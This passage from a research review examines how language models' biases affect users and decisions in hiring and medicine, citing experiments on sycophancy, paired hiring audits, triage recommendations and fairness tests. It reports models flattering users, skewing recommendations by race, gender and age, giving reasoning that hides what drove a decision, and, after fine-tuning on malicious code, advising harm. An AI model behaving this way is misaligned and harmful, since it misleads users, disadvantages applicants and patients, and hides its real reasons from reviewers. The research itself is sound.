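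Users may not avoid sycophantic models even when they have a choice. Another 500 participants had short conversations with all three kinds of model, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Many of them said it understood them best. Cheng and colleagues' participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies as better, so training on users' ratings could make sycophancy worse.

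### Learning a biased rule

People can also absorb a bias from many small examples without hearing an argument for it. The best-known experiments on this used pictures and did not involve language models. In one, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. After each judgement, participants saw the answer of an image classifier that called about 65% of the sets sad. The classifier had learned from earlier participants, who chose "sad" 53% of the time, and had amplified their bias.

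The researchers measured the judgement people made about each set before seeing the classifier's answer to it, so copying that answer can't explain the result. The share of "sad" judgements rose from 49.9% before people worked with the classifier to 56.3% while they did, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. Another group saw other people's answers, which were less biased than the classifier's, and showed no significant change.

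A second experiment found a much smaller effect. An algorithm's estimates of the share of dots moving right on a screen were 25 percentage points too high, but people's own estimates rose by only about two points, less than a tenth of the algorithm's bias.

The third experiment tested a bias that the researchers hadn't planted. When asked for pictures of financial managers, the image generator Stable Diffusion showed White men 85% of the time. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces of different races and genders, both before and after seeing these pictures. They picked a White man in 32.4% of trials before and 38.2% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. A control group that saw a balanced set of managers would have better tested whether the skew itself caused the change.

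*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people keep a bias learned from an AI once they no longer have its advice. The 243 participants decided whether fictional tissue samples showed a disease, based on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. For two of the three groups, a simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had 60% dark cells. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without help. The table shows how often people misclassified samples with 60% dark cells.

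| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI advice, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The task was easy, as the last row shows, so the advice caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided. After the advice stopped, the unwarned group still made four times as many errors as people who had never received it. Both groups that had received advice also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

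### Whether awareness and warnings help

People often fail to notice a bias, especially if they agree with it. When Jakesch and colleagues' assistant supported a participant's own view, only 10% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

Noticing a bias may not protect users much either. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of the people who talked to a partisan model recognised its bias, but the researchers found no significant difference between its influence on them and on the rest. The study may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. People may also have noticed the bias because the model was pushing them harder.

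Users can know how often a model is wrong without knowing which answers to reject. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, most people knew that the AI made mistakes. In one experiment, the unwarned group estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but still often followed its bad advice.

The evidence that knowing about AI protects people from the influence of biased answers is weak. Fisher and colleagues found that Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced less on policies that conservatives usually support. The other signs of protection were only marginally significant. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the difference could reflect confidence or education instead.

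Warnings have had mixed results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that they didn't reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant. Vicente and Matute tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In an experiment with 198 people, it lowered errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17% while people had the AI's advice, and roughly halved them afterwards. But in the larger experiment shown in the table, warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning helped, because once the advice stopped, only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who never had advice. That comparison is weak evidence, but the two experiments together suggest that the warning has some benefit.

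The way users are told about an AI's accuracy may also affect how many errors they make. In an experiment with 175 students, Vicente and Matute told some that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others that 80% were correct. Only the first message significantly reduced the students' errors compared with no message, and only in the second half of the phase with advice. The two messages did not differ significantly from each other.

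DiGiuseppe and Robison found a clearer effect with a more specific warning. They told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. This reduced the average change in belief by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, it reduced the share who completely abandoned it from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warned participants wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer message, which mentioned biases without specifying their direction, was significantly less effective, perhaps because people didn't know which claims to resist.

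However, the model's arguments in this experiment supported the view most economists hold, so the warning left more people with a misconception. A message that protects people from biased answers by lowering their trust in a model will also lower their trust in its accurate answers, unless it helps them tell the two apart.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured effects within minutes. Vicente and Matute's whole task took about 13 minutes, so it shows that a learned bias can persist after the advice stops, but not whether it lasts until the next day. The unwarned group's error rate had already fallen from 35% to 24% in the part of the task without the AI, and some of that drop must have come from participants no longer seeing the wrong label.

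Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for much longer, but the participants kept using the model throughout. The effect on where they would turn for advice appeared early and remained for all three weeks. Participants increasingly felt that the model understood them, while their certainty about their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. To find out whether these effects last after people stop using the model, researchers would have to end the conversations and survey the same people weeks later.

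Some evidence of longer-lasting change comes from medicine. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and others in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The clinicians seemed to have worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. The study had no randomised comparison group, though, so other causes are hard to rule out.

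### Small effects in a large population

An effect too small to notice in one person could matter if it moves millions of people in the same direction. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes this argument about writing assistants. The size of the total effect would depend on several quantities that nobody has measured for a real chatbot and a real political issue.

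Suppose a population is evenly split on a policy and opinions follow a bell curve. If a fraction $u$ of people discuss the policy with a slanted model, each moves by $d$ standard deviations, and a fraction $r$ of the effect lasts until they vote, then support changes by roughly

$$0.4 \times d \times u \times r.$$

With $d = 0.2$, half the population exposed and half the effect lasting, the change is two percentage points, which could decide a close referendum. If only a tenth of people are exposed and a tenth of the effect lasts, the change is less than 0.1 points. Both estimates assume that an ordinary slant is as persuasive as a planted one. If an ordinary slant has only a quarter of the effect, the first estimate falls to half a point.

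For total support to shift, the models' slants also have to favor the same side. If equal numbers of people used left-leaning and right-leaning models, the effects on total support would roughly cancel out, even though many individuals had changed their minds. Most current chatbots lean left on American political questions, so their effects would tend to add up. Sycophancy could instead push people on both sides further apart without changing the average. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people's political views more extreme.

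The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. Someone who used to get political news from a partisan website might become more moderate by asking a mildly slanted chatbot instead. Friends, newspapers and campaigns could counteract the chatbot's influence, but they may increasingly use the same models to write.

Older media show that effects of this kind can change how people vote. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the introduction of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But a news channel can reach the same viewers with political coverage every day, while participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment exchanged an average of only five messages with the model.

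## How bias reaches decisions about people

A biased model can harm people who never use it, such as applicants whose CVs it scores. How much of its bias reaches the outcome depends on the model's role. It may make the decision itself, as when an employer lets it reject applicants automatically. It may rank candidates or summarise their records for a person who then decides. Or it may advise the person affected, such as an applicant who asks a chatbot what salary to request or a patient who asks whether a pain needs urgent care.

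When a model ranks job applicants, its ranking can amount to a decision. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. That figure may be too low, because a recruiter who never reaches the bottom of a ranking might not count that as rejecting anyone.

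Bias is harder for others to notice when it appears in advice to the person affected. If a chatbot advises women to ask for lower salaries, an employer can pay a woman less by agreeing to what she asked for. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of three tasks, in which bias was largest in advice on salary negotiation and negligible in answers to a standard test.

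### Paired tests

A paired test changes one detail, such as the name on a CV, and compares the answers. Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. The CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

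In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

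Only the pairs with two different answers contribute to the gap. Suppose the model advances only the White-named candidate in $b$ pairs and only the Black-named candidate in $c$ pairs, out of $n$ pairs in total. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study, the gap was

$$\frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} \approx 2.1\%.$$

In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference. If names never mattered, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. A lead of 510 is almost 14 standard deviations from an even split.

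Since nothing else differed within a pair, the names must have caused the gap. It is less certain what the model inferred from them, because a name can also suggest someone's income or education.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, because real applicants don't come in matched pairs. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant.

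Suppose a screening tool advances 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$, which is below the threshold. The overall selection rate is 52.5%, so the test of significance gives

$$z = \frac{0.60-0.45}{\sqrt{0.525 \times 0.475 \times \left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.1.$$

This is above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the tool fails. If it had advanced 12 of 20 White applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but $z$ would be only 0.95 and chance could easily explain the difference.

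The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and it scores men a tenth of a standard deviation higher than women. If about half of all applicants pass, 52% of men and 48% of women do, a ratio of 0.92. If only about a tenth pass, the rates are 10.9% for men and 9.2% for women, a ratio of 0.84. The gap in percentage points is less than half as large, but the ratio has moved most of the way to the threshold. An audit that reports percentage points can therefore suggest less bias than one that reports ratios, even if the two audited models have the same preference.

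Combining results from many jobs can also hide adverse impact in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Its algorithms score people on how they play online games. They aren't language models, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. US guidelines test for adverse impact in each job, although the legal theory behind the test has been under federal review since 2025.

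A tool can pass a paired test and still fail the four-fifths rule. For example, it might ignore names but reward unpaid internships, which applicants from richer families can more easily afford. The reverse can also happen if a small preference for one group's names offsets that group's weaker average qualifications.

### Why hiring audits disagree

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with names and contact details removed. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. Every language model selected at least one racial group much less often than the group it selected most, with the lowest ratio of selection rates ranging from 0.64 to 0.81 across models. The lowest ratio was 0.96 for a specialised hiring model sold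 by the researchers' employer.

This audit is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks, because it wasn't a paired test and the researchers didn't compare the groups' qualifications. Some of the failures are also uncertain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77, for example, has a margin of error of 0.07. The two language models with a full breakdown both selected Asian candidates, not White candidates, at the highest rate. GPT-4o selected Black candidates at 96% of the rate for White candidates, and Llama 4 Maverick at 94%.

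Paired tests of recent models often find a preference in the other direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no bias with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, the models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points. In one Mistral model, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

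The job context changed the result even though the candidates and the anti-bias instructions stayed the same. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to phrases about diversity in Meta's company description, but the gap persisted after they removed those phrases. The form of the answer mattered as well. With Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no", and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (They used an older Claude model for this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

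The choice of model can reverse the direction of the bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. None of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and female names, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues think that changes in fine-tuning explain the reversal. This is plausible, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and they didn't test any model before and after fine-tuning. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of ten models. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age. The clearest effect was on age. Fine-tuned models were 3.6%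 less likely than their base versions to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction.

In the Olmo models, this age bias came from instruction tuning, the same stage that most improved the models' ability to match candidates' skills and experience to the job. Developers may have trained their models to avoid prejudice about race and gender but overlooked age, as they seem to have overlooked dialect.

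Audit results also differ because the audits test different tasks. Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions, and asked for a salary estimate. All five models estimated higher salaries for men, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. One of the five was from DeepSeek, whose V3.1 model favoured women by 2.1 points in Gao and colleagues' test of interview decisions. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model could predict that an employer will pay a man more, because men earn more on average, and still recommend interviewing the woman.

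Much of the salary gap came from the wording, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones, rather than from gender itself. When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The male-style descriptions raised it in every case.

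Finally, an audit can make a model look biased when it isn't. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that a standard forced-choice test produced an impact ratio of 0.39, which came from the format and the order of the candidates rather than from bias. For example, a model that always picked the first candidate would produce this ratio if one group came first 72% of the time. Bone and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every pair in both orders.

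### Removing names

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing names from CVs reduces gender bias. Five models scored 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, each under male and female names. CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender lowered the difference only to 0.14, which was not a significant change, while removing the names almost eliminated it.

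That last result was inevitable because the two versions of each CV differed only in the name, so removing it left the models with identical text. Real CVs contain other clues, and the standard Japanese format includes a photograph. Karvonen and Marks removed names but added membership of a university's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Beyond the Name* cites earlier work in which a candidate's listed languages were the main clue to ethnicity.

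Removing names can also lead a model to refuse to assess candidates. GPT-4o did so 42% of the time when Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a privacy marker.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal state. They found a direction $u$ that separates the model's representations of two groups, such as Black and White people, and the midpoint $m$ between the groups along that direction. While the model reads a CV, their program replaces each internal state $v$ with

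$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u.$$

Every candidate then has the same position along that direction, whatever the CV suggests about race, and the rest of the internal state stays the same. In the four open models the researchers tested, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points. It also worked for the university clues, even though they had found the direction using text that mentioned no universities. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer can do this only with a model whose internal numbers are available, which excludes most commercial chatbots.

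### Medical recommendations

In medicine, treating patients differently is sometimes justified. A doctor should consider a pregnancy test for a young woman with abdominal pain but not for a man with the same symptoms. A difference in care is justified if the detail that differs between the patients affects the likelihood of a disease or the risks and benefits of a treatment. A paired test can detect a difference, but judging whether it is justified requires medical evidence.

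The largest paired test is by Mahmud Omar and others, published in 2025. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises it. The researchers took 1,000 emergency cases and wrote 32 versions of each, changing the patient's social background but not the clinical facts. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients than for those with low or middle incomes.

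The difference in scans is the easiest to judge because a patient's income doesn't change what a scan can reveal. Mental health assessments are harder to judge because depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people. That could justify asking about a patient's mood, but hardly a sixfold difference in assessments among emergency patients with the same symptoms. Homelessness could reasonably change a plan for recovery at home, but it isn't in itself a reason for an invasive procedure. According to the review, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences.

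It is also unclear which patients the models treated worse. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 40% of rich patients and 30% of poor ones. Some rich patients are getting unnecessary scans if guidelines support a scan in 30% of these cases, but some poor patients are missing scans they need if guidelines support it in 40%. Recommending more invasive procedures for Black patients could expose them to needless risk, even though it looks like extra care.

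One way to avoid these difficulties is to choose cases in which the patient's background should matter little. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* used 19 such cases, including headaches, coughs and chest pain. It varied each patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, which also gave 32 versions per case. Sex and ethnicity can still affect some of these diagnoses, but education and insurance should rarely change which diseases a doctor considers.

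A gap may also affect only people with one combination of characteristics, such as Black women, and disappear in averages for race or sex alone. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested sex and race together in emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It also found that language models handled missing or unfamiliar data better than conventional machine learning. A hospital could have good reasons to use a language model with some bias, especially if its staff have similar biases.

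### Choosing candidates with biased advice

These audits test models on their own, but a person often makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues studied how biased advice affects that decision in an experiment with 528 Americans. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control the level of bias. They based the moderate level on the bias of three real models.

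Participants had to choose three candidates, so those who avoided the unqualified one had to favour one group. The table shows how often they chose both White candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Bias in the AI's advice | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
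| Moderate, against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants had no clear racial preference of their own, but they copied moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. In some conditions, the advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on professional recruiters. The participants were recruited online, had little time and faced no consequences for a bad choice. The CVs were also equally good by design, so following the AI's advice was an easy way to break a tie. When one candidate is clearly better, people may rely on it less.

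*People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing job candidates reduced participants' bias by 13%. But none of the paper's direct comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it afterwards was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on the test to reduce bias.

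### How much of the model's gap remains

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how a person's decisions combine with a model's advice. Let $g_m$ be the gap between two groups' selection rates if everyone follows the model, $g_p$ the gap if people decide alone, and $f$ the share of cases in which people follow the model. The final gap is

$$g = f g_m + (1-f)\, g_p.$$

Suppose the model favours men by 10 percentage points, recruiters favour them by 2 when deciding alone, and recruiters follow the model in 70% of cases. The final gap is $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$ points. If they followed it in only 30% of cases, the gap would still be 4.4 points, more than twice the gap without the model.

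Two opposite biases can also cancel out. If recruiters favour men by 4 points, the model favours women by 6, and recruiters follow it 40% of the time, the final gap is zero. An audit of the final decisions would find no gender gap, yet a candidate's chances would still depend on gender and on whether the recruiter followed the model.

The formula assumes that people follow the advice equally often for both groups, that the cases where they follow it are typical, and that seeing it doesn't change their own judgement in the other cases. The first assumption matters a lot. Suppose a model recommends half of the men and half of the women, and a recruiter accepts 90% of the recommended men but only 70% of the recommended women, and rejects everyone else. The recruiter will select 45% of men and 35% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points, even though the model recommended both groups at the same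 rate.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how often Wilson and colleagues' participants followed the advice. People with no advice favoured White candidates 49.3% of the time, and severe bias towards White candidates raised this to 90.4%. If $f$ is the share who followed the advice,

$$f = \frac{90.4-49.3}{100-49.3} \approx 0.81.$$

For moderate bias in the same direction, the result is about 1.05. A share cannot exceed 1, but the excess is small enough to be noise. The contrast still suggests that people follow advice less when its bias is obvious, so a real model with a mild bias might pass on a larger fraction of that bias than a model with an extreme bias would.

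### Whether human review removes the bias

A study of real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of its two researchers works. For each vacancy, a matching algorithm (not a chatbot) recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could examine the list before searching the CV database themselves, or skip the list.

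The researchers divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. The ratio would have been 0.70 if recruiters had contacted the algorithm's top candidates. It was 0.81 when recruiters searched for themselves instead and 0.85 when they used both methods, so human review narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The combined result was better than either method alone. The formula above can't produce this, because a weighted average always lies between its two parts. Seeing the algorithm's list may have changed how recruiters searched afterwards. The candidates they contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.79, while those they then found themselves had 0.88. The vacancies may also have differed, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The ratio compares the selected candidates with the whole database, so a surplus of vacancies in male-dominated fields would lower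 it even if nobody preferred men.

The Danish recruiters had advantages that many reviewers lack. They couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or genders, they viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, and they could add people the algorithm had missed. A manager who receives only a shortlist can't add anyone the model left out.

Reviewers also can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either and gave only ordinary reasons, such as the candidate's experience. To find out whether review works, an employer would have to compare each job's selection rates before and after it.

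### When many employers use the same model

A rejected applicant can normally try elsewhere, but when employers share a screening system, it can reject the same people repeatedly. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about one in a thousand people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same model with the same criteria, half will be. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses this kind of example to explain the problem. Many employers share suppliers. Nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, and in June 2026 a US judge ruled that Workday must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

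Using different models may not solve the problem, because models tend to make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each firm ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement on whom to reject is reasonable, because the firms all advertised the same job and some applicants didn't suit it. But the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same ways, and the more accurate models had more similar errors.

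Fine-tuning seems to increase this agreement. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, the share of applicants rejected by all ten models rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the fine-tuned ones, partly because the fine-tuned models agreed more about who was qualified. But the fine-tuned models' share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age, mainly because of the bias against older applicants.

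In the pymetrics data, 4% of real applicants who applied for ten positions were rejected by the algorithms every time, more than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. Still, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant passed at least 52. Repeated rejection therefore depended partly on where people applied.

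*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model excludes more people overall. If ten firms each have one vacancy, ten people get jobs whichever models the firms use. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the best of those who remain, so another firm may still hire someone the first rejected. A shared model may change only who is left without a job. Separate models could also exclude the same group if each is biased against it for a different reason.

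This argument depends on firms working down a ranking until they fill their vacancies. Many screening tools instead reject everyone below a fixed score, as pymetrics usually did. An applicant below that score doesn't move up when stronger candidates take other jobs, and a firm that runs out of acceptable candidates may leave the post empty.

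## When the same learned pattern helps and when it harms

The kind of learned association that leads a model to favour some applicants' names can also help it recognise a stereotype or account for the rarity of breast cancer in men. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that this overlap makes harmful bias unavoidable in any model of the current design.

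### Whether harmful bias is inevitable

The argument has three premises:

1. Language models learn from the distribution of words, meaning which words appear together and how often.
2. That distribution reflects definitions, facts and prejudices all at once.
3. Nothing in the training tells the model which of these lies behind a pattern.

Resnik's example is the word "nurse". By definition, a nurse is a healthcare worker. A nurse is also likely to wear blue at work and a dress to a formal occasion, but only because of how society currently is. Nobody objects to guessing that someone is a nurse from their blue work clothes. But it would be rude to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics support it. A program that predicts text treats all three associations as words that tend to occur together.

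The premise about word distributions describes pre-training accurately, and it explains why deleting stereotyped sentences may not remove the stereotype. Models also learn indirect associations. "Les Misérables" and "Thermopylae" rarely appear together, but a model can connect them because both appear near "outnumbered". A model could link nurses to women in the same way. The premise fits finished assistants less well because developers also train them on human judgements and on tasks with checkable answers. Resnik accepts that his conclusion might not hold for models trained on carefully selected text, or on more than text.

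The distribution mixes facts with prejudices, but whether a pattern is acceptable depends on its use as well as its type. A costume designer can use the fact about dresses without offending anyone. Resnik suggests that future models could separate a word's stable meaning from associations that vary with context. Because gender isn't part of the meaning of "nurse", this might stop a model from guessing a nurse's gender. But a doctor needs to know that breast cancer is rare in men, and that isn't part of the meaning of "man" either.

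The most doubtful claim is that nothing in training separates the helpful patterns from the harmful ones. The prediction loss has no term for whether an inference is acceptable, but a model could learn which inferences cause offence from text in which people object to stereotypes. Resnik agrees that a model can describe the distinction, and perhaps answer without bias when asked, but he argues that good answers don't prove the underlying bias has gone, citing Hofmann and colleagues' work on dialect. He also acknowledges that he hasn't proved that models fail to encode the distinction.

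Fine-tuning is an obvious way to supply what pre-training lacks, because judges can mark a stereotyped answer as bad. Resnik doubts that this is enough. The judges are few and have biases, and norms can change faster than developers release models, as norms about shaking hands did within weeks in 2020. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point preserves its prejudices along with its knowledge. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. When Jan Betley and others trained models to write malicious code, the models also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that an unhappy user have their husband killed.

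These are good reasons to expect fine-tuning to be imperfect, but they don't show that it must fail. Preference training raised women's share of the OLMo model's texts by about 17 percentage points, so it can change a model considerably. Betley's result may even count against Resnik. If learning to write malicious code makes unrelated advice more harmful, the model probably already represents something the two share. Pre-training may therefore separate harmful text from harmless text better than he assumes, although this doesn't mean that it separates prejudice from fact.

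Even if bias is inevitable, how much harm it causes is a separate question. Resnik looked for systematic studies of real-world harm from language models' biases and had great difficulty finding any. Nearly all the research tests models under artificial conditions. He argues that evidence of potential harm should be enough to justify caution, as it is for a new drug.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

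When a model can't tell a prejudice from a relevant fact, making it ignore group membership altogether can also lead to errors, as Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) show in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men, so a model that describes it as applying equally to men and women is wrong. They use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to recognise when a difference between groups matters.

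Most fairness tests don't measure this ability. Of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 rest on the assumption that a fair model treats groups identically. The researchers therefore wrote eight new tests with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. To answer correctly, a model must distinguish between two groups in half the questions and treat them the same in the other half.

Four of the tests are about facts, including US law. One question is about a clothing shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads. The shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it must allow a hijab because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four tests depend on value judgments, such as which of two assumptions about people is more harmful.

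Each test produces two scores. Let $A$ be the number of correct distinctions in the 1,000 questions that call for one, and $W$ the number of distinctions a model draws in the 1,000 questions that don't. Then

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}.$$

A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 unwarranted ones would score 0.60 and 0.75. Random guessing gives one third on both.

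Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Among ten models from 2024, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Given such instructions, models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither gender was.

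Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the four value-based tests to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. To discourage this, they had each model decide whether group membership mattered before answering each question. In a further condition, they replaced the model's decision with the correct one. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

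| Test | Difference awareness, one step | Difference awareness, two steps | All questions correct, one step | All questions correct, two steps | All questions correct, given the right first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful assumption | 17% | 42% | 57% | 69% | 73% |
| More harmful statement | 27% | 44% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 90% | 60% | 52% | 86% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 56% | 68% | 61% | 82% |

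Splitting the question into two steps raised difference awareness on every test, but it mostly replaced one shortcut with another, and on two tests the model got fewer questions right overall. For affirmative action, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, although it mattered in only half. The figures imply that it correctly recommended equal treatment in about 14% of the cases that called for it, down from 44%.

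The last column is more encouraging, because the model answered most questions about affirmative action and cultural appropriation correctly once it had the correct first step. If someone provides the context, it can therefore supply some of the distinction that Resnik finds missing from training. On harmful statements, however, the model did almost as well with the wrong first step (68%) as with the right one.

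Zhang and colleagues also looked for the distinction inside seven open models. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the first step changed, then switched off 100 of them in each layer. Accuracy fell by 14.2 points on questions that call for a distinction and by 20.4 points on those that call for equal treatment. Switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively, so the models do use the selected neurons. But the researchers had put the right first step in the prompt, and the neurons may only carry that information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models can draw the distinction themselves.

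A low score on these four tests doesn't always mean a model made errors, because some of the answers marked correct are value judgements. The affirmative action test counts extra help for Black Americans as correct in occupations such as university teaching, where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those questions differently. The questions about law and employment statistics are better evidence that treating groups identically can be a mistake.

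### A patient, a nurse and a job applicant

Resnik proposes a way to define harmful bias that helps with practical cases. It compares a model's output $o$ when it uses all the information it has with its output when it uses only the information it is allowed to use:

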